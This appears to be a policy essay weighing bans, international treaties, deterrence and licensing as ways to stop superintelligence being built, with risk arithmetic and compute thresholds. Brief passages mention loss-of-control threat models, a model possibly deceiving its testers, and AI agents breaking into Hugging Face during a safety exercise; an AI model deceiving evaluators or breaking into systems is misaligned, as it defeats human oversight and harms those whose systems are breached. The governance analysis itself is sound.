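The displacement argument is older than today's AI. In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, wrote an article for *Wired* about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared products that can copy themselves, such as an engineered germ or a molecule-sized machine, because a single accident could spread without limit. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. He was encouraged that the United States had abandoned biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so enemies could have copied any that the United States developed.

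In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Kurzweil (2000) shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. He argued that if society abandoned broad areas of technology, development would continue underground without ethics or regulation, and "less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He also thought it hopeless to forbid nanotechnology as a field, because it results from a general trend towards smaller components that countless separate projects are pursuing.

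Kurzweil accepted some prohibitions. He supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, and his example was a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance. So he objected to the breadth of Joy's proposal. A broad ban risks more displacement because it turns everyone in an industry into a potential lawbreaker and leaves customers without a legal supplier, whereas most engineers would still have well-paid lawful work under a narrow one.

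The Statement on Superintelligence is fairly narrow by this standard. It covers only superintelligence in the usual sense and describes other AI tools favorably. Kurzweil's objection applies more strongly to the Sanders and Casar bill because the bill uses a looser definition.

Some critics doubt that a narrow ban would stay narrow. Dean Ball, who helped draft the American government's AI Action Plan, said he didn't understand how existing research could proceed if developers first had to prove superintelligence safe, according to the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*. If he is right, the ban would also stop some of the research needed to lift it. Kurzweil had a similar complaint about the 2023 letter calling for a pause on AI "more powerful than GPT-4". In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023), he called this criterion too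 vague and warned that those who paused might fall far behind companies or nations that disagreed.

### Who would carry on

Ben Goertzel, who leads an open-source project to build AI with human-level general intelligence, applied the futility argument to Bostrom's book. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) observes that many actors around the world are developing advanced technologies for their own reasons. Stopping all of them would take "a global police state of some sort", which he thinks would be ethically questionable and probably wouldn't work. He doubts the value of stopping AI alone, because AI could protect people from other dangerous technologies. He expects AI to be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, which need specialised materials and expensive machinery and have little immediate commercial use outside war.

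Frontier AI now needs specialised and expensive machinery too. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* argues that a ban today therefore wouldn't have to be particularly invasive. The need for this machinery also makes terrorists and criminal gangs unlikely to take over frontier development soon, whatever they might do with a leaked model. But Goertzel's point about commerce has become stronger, because companies can now make a great deal of money from AI. For now, companies and states are the violators to worry about.

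The displacement argument works best for states. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States and China are investing heavily in AI because it could amplify a state's power. If the United States alone banned superintelligence, a Chinese developer could continue openly and legally, and could try to hire the Americans who had lost their projects.

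Tegmark answers that there are two races. In the first, countries compete for economic and military dominance, which he thinks they can win with AI tools they control. The second is a race to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He considers this suicidal and expects the Chinese Communist Party to forbid it because the Party wants to stay in power. His evidence for this is thin. He repeats Elon Musk's account of a 2023 meeting where Musk told Chinese officials that a superintelligence would end up running China. Tegmark says China issued its first AI regulations within a month, but that doesn't show that the warning caused them.

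In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) also argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, agrees and recommends that Britain ban superintelligence at home before building a coalition of states to ban it globally. This reasoning depends on what governments believe. A government that expects to control its superintelligence would see another country's ban as an opportunity, and one that fears superintelligence might still race if it expected its rival to.

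Sanders and Casar's bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, so they aren't assuming that China will stop by itself. Castro's objection therefore applies fully only if the agreements and controls fail.

### A ban that 95 per cent obey

Suppose 20 developers could build superintelligence, and 19 of them would obey a ban. Each of the 19 would have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it went ahead, and the reckless one would have a 10 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but they show what the answer depends on. Without a ban all 20 go ahead, and if their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

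1 − (0.99<sup>19</sup> × 0.90) ≈ 26%.

With the ban, only the reckless developer goes ahead, and the chance is 10 per cent if it takes as much care as before. It might well take less, because a developer working in secret can't invite outside testers and has a reason to hurry before somebody discovers the project. But the reckless developer's risk would have to rise from 10 to more than 26 per cent before the ban did more harm than good. If the other 19 were much safer, with a risk of 0.1 per cent each, the break-even point would be only about 12 per cent, and a small loss of care would make the ban harmful.

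In this calculation, every project is a separate danger. But many opponents of a ban think a good superintelligence would protect everyone from the bad ones. Mindplex calls this the only viable safeguard, and Goertzel imagines an "AGI Nanny" that would keep humanity from destroying itself with its own technology. If the first superintelligence can stop all the others, the number of projects matters much less than who finishes first.

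Suppose, then, that without a ban a careful developer has a 95 per cent chance of finishing first and a reckless one has a 5 per cent chance. The careful developer's superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the reckless developer's has a 30 per cent chance. The total risk is

(0.95 × 5%) + (0.05 × 30%) = 6.25%.

A leaky ban leaves only the reckless developer. If that developer is certain to succeed, the risk is 30 per cent, almost five times the risk without a ban. In this case the displacement argument is correct, and the ban makes matters much worse.

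But the authorities might stop the violator, or other people might learn how to make superintelligence safe before the violator finishes. If its chance of finishing before either happens is *s*, the risk under the ban is *s* × 30 per cent. That is lower than 6.25 per cent only when *s* is below about 21 per cent, which means roughly four violators in five would have to fail.

That requirement is much easier to meet if the careful developer is less safe than it thinks. If its chance of causing a catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 5, the total risk without a ban is about 25 per cent, and the ban is better even if the violator succeeds five times in six. In the debate that Shapira published, Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90 per cent without regulation, while Ball estimated the chance of doom at about 0.1 per cent. Two people that far apart could agree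 on how often violators would evade a ban and still disagree about whether to have one.

Whether the violator finishes depends largely on the size and speed of its project. A hidden site of 100 megawatts might have about a ninth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. If it took 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about 200 times as much as Grok 4, Colossus 2 would need a little under four years at the efficiency of the Grok 4 run, and the hidden site would need about 35. If better methods cut the requirement to a tenth, the times would fall to about four and a half months and three and a half years. The hidden site would still take about nine times as long, but it would finish about three years after Colossus 2 instead of about three decades after.

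A ban could also slow the search for better methods. Violators would have no new work from law-abiding developers to copy, so they would have to pay for more of the failed experiments themselves, though they would start with everything already published.

A state that rejects the ban doesn't have to hide, and 5 per cent of the developers could own far more than 5 per cent of the chips. If the United States stopped alone, and China as a whole is as far behind as Huawei's site at Horinger, superintelligence might be delayed by about two years, and China would build it. An American who trusts American developers much more than Chinese ones would reasonably think the delay wasn't worth that.

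A ban that some developers ignore is worse than no ban if the violators are nearly as advanced as the leading developers and much more careless than those who stopped, especially if those who stopped would have built something safe in time to protect everyone else. It is better than no ban if the violators are small and slow, or if the law-abiding developers were likely to lose control of their AI.

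### Laws against murder

People also break the laws against murder, and hardly anyone concludes that murder should be legal. This is a good reply to the claim that a ban is useless because somebody will break it. The usual answer is that a murder law can succeed even if it misses some killers, because one murder doesn't end the world, but a ban on superintelligence may fail completely if it misses one developer.

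That answer shows that a leaky ban may not be enough, but not that having no ban is better. If a single failure could be fatal, 19 more attempts make things worse unless one of them protects everybody. Suppose each active developer has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. With 20 developers, the catastrophe comes after about a year and a half on average, and with one, after 20 years. The ban fails eventually, but it gives people much longer to make AI safe or improve enforcement. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, makes a similar case for delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, and it proposes a delay until 2040.

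The difference between murder and the end of the world is also a problem for people who would rather rely on defences than on a ban. Kurzweil took comfort from computer viruses. He estimated that, thanks to the defences people developed, viruses did less than a tenth of 1 per cent as much harm as computers and networks did good. He admitted that viruses are rarely deadly, but expected society to respond far more intensely to something that was. People were able to develop those defences after viruses had begun to spread because the early ones did limited damage. If the first uncontrolled superintelligence could be fatal, people would need a working defence before they had seen an attack.

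## The view that an international agreement can hold

Daniel Castro's complaint that China won't stop just because the United States does is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, and supporters of an international agreement accept it. They want the two countries to stop together and then prevent everyone else from continuing, including developers and governments that never agreed to stop.

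Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the most detailed plan for such an agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and wrote the plan as a treaty, with articles, definitions and notes on precedent. The treaty would prevent superintelligence from being built until people know how to build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. They describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses.

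Supporters of this view are confident because only a few companies supply the hardware for AI. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them, ASML in the Netherlands is the only source of the most precise lithography machines, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. If the governments that control this supply can keep chips from a reckless developer, they don't need to persuade or deter him.

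### Who joins

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The hardware at Horinger suggests a longer lag, but Chinese developers have done well with fewer chips. If both countries stopped while others continued, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The agreement therefore begins with the United States and China but aims to include every country.

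The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The United States and China would both have to consent to any new decision. A technical body would do the daily work, such as reviewing training runs and proposing changes to the limits. Its director-general could change a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

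In Bostrom's calculation, a treaty that needs twenty signatures usually fails because somebody refuses by mistake. Starting with two members avoids this problem, because the two states that matter most can begin even if another state refuses. But either of them can stop the Council from acting, and one of them may be the violator.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates signing an international agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest following the approach used for nuclear weapons. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

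### What members may train

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they propose limiting compute instead.

| Compute used | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval | About a week on 16 H100 chips |
| Training from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it | Up to two years on 16 H100 chips |
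| Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden | DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10<sup>24</sup> |
| Further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Forbidden | About ten weeks on 16 H100 chips |

Grok 4 used about 500 times the treaty's compute limit, which is a tenth of the 10<sup>25</sup> limit in the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill. Scher and colleagues set it below the best models of 2025 because better methods will get more capability out of the same compute. They admit that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI would need.

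Existing models would stay legal. Between 50 and 100 of them had passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and many are open-weight, so no government could recall them. The lower limit on further training is meant to keep developers from starting with one of these models and improving it.

Before a training run in the middle range, a developer must show inspectors the code and the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an official list. An American company would therefore need a Chinese inspector's approval to train a medium-sized model, and this clause is probably the hardest to get through the US Senate. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

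### Where the chips go

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training if they don't know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s at a declared site. Sixteen of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Members would update a register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that members could not hide a missing chip by reporting it broken. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory, and the Council could cap yearly production to prevent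 a member from building up a stockpile and then leaving the agreement.

Inspectors also have to tell what the chips are doing. With 2025 methods, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one. Slow cables between the chips would therefore let a company keep running its chatbot but not train a new model. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If these measures left too much doubt, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

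### Research as a treaty term

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which needs no permission, would match today's forbidden run of 10<sup>24</sup>. They therefore want to restrict research as well, though they call this "controversial and normally a bad idea".

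The restrictions would cover work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would either prohibit a topic or allow it under monitoring. Members would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't also advance general capabilities.

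This part of the plan resembles the relinquishment of knowledge that Joy wanted and Kurzweil thought hopeless. Ideas are harder to track than chips, which have serial numbers. Scher and colleagues answer that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. An unfamiliar method in a monitored training run would also be evidence of forbidden research.

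Their precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. The Act shows that a democracy can pass such a law, but its constitutionality is unsettled, and it didn't stop *The Progressive* from publishing how a hydrogen bomb works. A research ban that some people evaded could still slow the field a good deal, because people working in secret would have few new papers to learn from and no large computing clusters for experiments.

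### One violator, from purchase to arrest

Suppose the agreement is in force, and an engineer in a member country decides to train a frontier model anyway. He has about $62 million, enough to buy 2,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

The developer cannot buy this many chips in the ordinary way, because the seller would have to deliver them to a declared site. He therefore looks outside the system, where each owner may keep up to 16 chips. At least 125 owners would have to sell him all of theirs. Combining the chips is itself a violation, and any of the owners could report him.

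Suppose nobody does, and he installs the chips in a warehouse. If each chip uses as much power as Grok 4's did, together they draw about 2.5 megawatts, a small fraction of what a frontier data centre uses. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find, and they are unsure about sites with 1,000, so the engineer's warehouse is in the uncertain range.

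At the optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume, his chips pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about six days, so he has probably broken the treaty before anyone notices. But he is still far from the frontier. Repeating the Grok 4 run at that run's own speed would take him 14 years, so the authorities would have a long time to catch him even if they missed the initial violation.

Better methods would shorten that time. If the compute required kept falling threefold a year, somebody who started three years later could match Grok 4 on the same chips in about six months. The engineer's best hope is therefore to research better methods, which the treaty forbids. He would have to do the research himself or hire people whom inspectors may interview.

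Eventually an employee reveals the run, and the government must halt it and report it to the technical body. Under the draft's definitions, unauthorised work above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. If national law copied this, the developer couldn't plead that he never expected the experiment to get that far. The police seize the chips without any country having to threaten war.

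A developer is much harder to restrain if his government is protecting him. Other members could demand an inspection at short notice, impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project. But the Executive Council must approve such inspections, and its decisions need the consent of every member. As Article III stands, the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The other country would then have to rely on its spies and satellites, and could leave the agreement if it objected to what they found.

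### States that stay outside

A state that never signs hasn't broken a promise, so the agreement would restrain it mainly by limiting its access to computing hardware. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them, and would control sales of other advanced chips too. It could still rent computing power in member countries under supervision, though members could withdraw that access as well. Joining would let it own AI chips without provoking the others. If it stayed out and worked towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the work by other means.

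Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the same institute, describe those means more bluntly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that other powers should tell such a state that its data centre frightens them and ask it not to build. If it builds anyway, they say, the other powers should destroy the site by sabotage, cyberattack or air strike. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

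That follows if the data centre would otherwise kill everyone. But governments would also have to be strongly convinced that it would. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies a treaty. A president who accepted that figure might sign the treaty but still refuse to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country if his advisers disagreed about what it was for.

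Other supporters give reasons to expect few such confrontations. If Andrea Miotti is right that no country has an interest in building an AI that could wipe out humanity, a government that understands the danger has little reason to stay out of an agreement. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares the danger of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons and says only international cooperation can prevent a reckless race. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in 2025 that scientific moratoriums have worked before. These are good reasons for governments to want an agreement, but they are less reassuring about a government that signs one and cheats because it expects others to.

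### Where the plan is weak

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding obligations as governments become more worried. Members could also gather the chips in stages, for example by declaring sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following thirty. This would give inspectors time to learn their job, but also give a cheating state more time to hide its chips.

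Even the complete agreement would leave the chips intact, so a state that openly withdrew could start training almost at once. If members destroyed the chips and the factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose access to existing AI. They are relying on other states to act quickly enough against a member that left.

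They also admit that the plan could fail if somebody found a way to build powerful AI with few chips. In August 2025 they judged that existing AI systems didn't obviously contribute enough to research to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. If that changes, inspectors will also have to monitor how people use finished models, which would be more intrusive and, Scher and colleagues say, might become impossible. The treaty therefore gets weaker the longer governments wait to sign it.

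They acknowledge other drawbacks: the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and a government could abuse the monitoring. But they think superintelligence itself would concentrate power far more than the monitoring would.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments that won't admit each other's inspectors may still be able to frighten each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its plan on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

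Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the AI powers are already in a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that races for superintelligence could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Its rivals lose either way, so they have a motive to sabotage the project, whether by secretly spoiling a training run or by bombing the data centre. A government that expects this has less reason to try.

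For this to work, rivals must see the project in time, its builder must believe they will act, and an attack must not grow into a general war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend making data centres more transparent, announcing in advance how a state would escalate, and building the centres far from cities.

It is hard to meet all these conditions at once. Suppose rivals have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a project in time, an 80 per cent chance of acting if they notice, and an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if they act. The chance that they stop it is

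0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%.

These figures are invented, but they show how three fairly reliable steps can together succeed only about half the time. Nuclear deterrence can work despite that much doubt because a state that launches a nuclear attack may lose its cities, whereas a state that loses a data centre to sabotage can build another. If it expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance, it may think a 49 per cent chance of success is well worth the risk. Repeated sabotage could still delay it for years, longer than an unsigned treaty would.

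Published critics have focused on what rivals can see and when they should act. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that AI development is gradual and has no line as clear as the use of a nuclear weapon, so rivals would have to decide when an ordinary data centre had become part of a bid for dominance. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, wrote, also in 2025, that superintelligence deterrence has an "observability problem" because spies might miss a dangerous project, or mistake a harmless one for a threat and provoke an attack on it.

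Greater transparency would help with Arnold's problem, but a state that opens its data centres to its rivals has already accepted much of what the treaty requires. Wildeford's objection is easier to answer if states agree on a threshold beforehand, and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be enough. The treaty in turn needs some threat behind it in case a member withdraws. Scher and colleagues accept this, arguing that gathering chips in known places strengthens deterrence because it makes them easier to disable.

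The two plans still differ on what everyone does in the meantime. The treaty would stop frontier training, while Hendrycks and colleagues want states to compete, make more of their own chips and adopt AI in their armed forces, as long as nobody makes a bid for dominance. Their plan offers little protection if an ordinary company loses control of its next model before any rival government feels threatened.

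### Someone who can't be deterred

The threat of having his data centre bombed won't deter a terrorist who hopes to end civilization, so Hendrycks and colleagues would try to keep dangerous AI out of his hands. They would track chips and stop smuggling, protect the parameters of advanced models from theft, and have AI companies block dangerous requests, much as companies that make DNA to order can refuse to produce known pathogens. Scher and colleagues would also keep chips from such people, through the register and export controls. The rival plans are nearly the same here, and they work for as long as a dangerous AI needs more chips than a terrorist can collect unnoticed.

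Open-weight models are a weak point in the treaty because he can already download one, and the limit on further training would be hard to enforce against him. Sixteen H100s, which he could legally keep at home without telling anybody, would pass 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about 73 days. That wouldn't give him a superintelligence by any method now known, but he could modify an existing model considerably.

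Even if a ruler can't be deterred, he needs a large site, which other states can attack. If he has nuclear weapons, they may decide not to, and would then have to rely on cutting off his chips and on sabotage they could deny. These measures are much more promising against most nuclear-armed states outside the proposed Council, which have no advanced chip industry, than against China, which makes its own AI chips. Both plans depend on Beijing's cooperation or at least its caution.

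### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these AI discussions as candid and constructive. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American account of the summit.

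Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so Washington's title doesn't mean that the two sides are negotiating a limit on superintelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House promised the next exchange by November and Beijing said it would take place in November.

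The incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, so such a break-in is plausible. Before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on what counts as serious. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

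Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there and share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, Trump announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them.

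Bessent also said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even a written version wouldn't limit which AI systems either country trains.

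The two governments have not announced a compute threshold, a register of chips or inspections. They are at most at the confidence-building stage of the path that Scher and colleagues propose. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. A president with that view could still set up a hotline, but he could hardly give Chinese inspectors a veto over American training runs.

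The rivalry over chips may be weakening the treaty's foundation. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the world will have a second supply of advanced chips, which American export controls can't cut off and which inspectors could monitor only with Beijing's consent. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

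## The view that licensing and national law can restrain the developers who matter

A government can regulate companies on its own territory even if it can't agree on limits with its rivals. Supporters of licensing think this would restrain most of the developers who matter, because few companies can yet afford a training run like Grok 4's, and a court can enforce the law against such a company through its staff, its bank or whoever rents it chips.

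Licensing could help a good deal even if it missed a developer. In Bostrom's example of five developers, an authority that stopped four out of five mistakes would lower the chance that one of them wrongly goes ahead from 23 to about 5 per cent. If one developer avoided the authority, the chance would still fall to nearly 9 per cent. Nobody knows how many mistakes a real authority would stop, and it would stop fewer if it shared the developers' blind spots.

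### How a licence would work

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, set out an early proposal for licensing frontier AI. It pointed out that governments already require permission for air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Fines and prosecutions come after a violation, whereas a licence lets the authority look at a project beforehand.

Anderljung and colleagues considered separate licences for developing a model and for releasing it widely. A release licence resembles the approval a drug needs before anyone can sell it. They doubted that it would be enough, because somebody could steal the model before its release, and the developer might already be using it internally or letting outside workers test it. A development licence would apply earlier. Similarly, the United States already requires builders of experimental aircraft to get a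 special certificate before testing them.

A company that wanted to train a model above some compute threshold would first have to register. The US government's Select Agent Program already requires this of people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins, along with security checks and inspections.

Next, the company would submit evidence of safety. Before training, it would show how it protects the model's parameters from theft and what it thinks could go wrong. During and after training, it would test whether the model could, for instance, help someone design a biochemical weapon, and whether it reliably does what the company intends. Outside experts would examine the results. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest testing a partly trained copy, since a dangerous ability might appear before training ends.

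The authority would then approve or refuse. A US Senate bill from December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, never became law but shows how this step might work. A new office in the Commerce Department would have had 90 days to review a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It could have blocked the release if the developer hadn't done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, and the developer could have asked for a second review or appealed. The office would have had no power to require tests for any other danger, so a model that might escape human control could have passed if it didn't help anyone with weapons or hacking.

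After approval, inspectors could visit the company, demand records and order audits. If a new danger emerged, the company would have to repeat its risk assessment. If the authority was still dissatisfied, it could withdraw the licence, as bank supervisors can, and the company could no longer lawfully sell its product. Regulators can also act against individuals. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can bar people from serving as directors of listed companies.

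Anderljung and colleagues were cautious about their own proposal. They thought licensing might be too burdensome for the models of 2023 and would be justified only if models came to pose severe risks to public safety. They also warned that early rules could lock in poor standards, that a regulator with too few experts could fall under the industry's influence, and that licensing could strengthen the leading companies.

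The tests are probably the weakest part of licensing. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were at an early stage and that a model might deceive its testers. A licensing authority with poor tests would approve dangerous models, and its approval might make everyone else less careful.

### Developers who never apply

A reckless developer might not apply for a licence, and the law would then have to reach her through the people she deals with. The 2024 bill, for example, would have required cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips to record a customer's name and internet address, where the customer would use the product, and who ultimately owned the business. They would also have had to report customers who might threaten national security. Anyone who owned a large data centre would have had to tell the government where it was.

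The bill had two large gaps. Sellers would have had to check only foreign customers, so an American could have bought chips unchecked. Data centres would have had to be reported only if they could perform at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision. A warehouse with 2,000 chips would have been far below that limit. Congress could close both gaps by including American customers and lowering the limit, but many more ordinary businesses would have to fill in the forms. Smuggled chips would still escape the sellers' checks.

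Besides keeping records, sellers can require checks on where their chips are. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia, under pressure over sales to China, announced in November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

An unlicensed company would also struggle to raise money from investors. Most of them fund AI because they expect it to be sold, so they would have little reason to back a product that nobody could lawfully buy. A lack of investors wouldn't stop a government, or a billionaire who paid for the project himself.

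Employees are the most likely to know about a forbidden training run. Illinois's new AI law gives them confidential ways to report safety concerns and protects them from retaliation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In California, certain employees can sue an employer who retaliates and can recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

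The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the General Assembly, defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who only connects the chips may not qualify. A reckless developer might have no safety staff, in which case none of its employees would qualify.

Some employees seem willing to speak up. A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind publicly supported the Sanders and Casar bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who publicly support banning what their employers are trying to build would probably report an illegal project, though the head of a secret project would try not to hire them.

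### The rules in late 2026

No American developer needs a licence to train a frontier model. Congress still had no comprehensive AI law on 2 December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with mostly the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is stricter. The White House accord is a promise that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made alongside President Trump in September 2026.

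| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Largest penalty | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with the strictest duties above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Military projects and models kept off the EU market |
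| California's SB 53 | Developers that train above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | Smaller training runs; companies with less revenue escape most duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in California |
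| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | Much as in California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in California |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | Everyone else |

The state laws mainly require disclosure. None bars a company from training a model because it would be too dangerous. The European Commission comes closer to having that power. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall those models. For a company with $50 billion in yearly sales, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion.

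The state penalties are tiny by comparison. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum in Illinois as $1 million for a first violation. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on computing in 2026, that is about $1 million every ten minutes. A penalty of that size matters mainly because customers, investors and other regulators would hear about it.

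Illinois has a rule that slightly resembles a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but the state doesn't have to be satisfied that the model is safe. According to a fact sheet from the software reseller Carahsoft, the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

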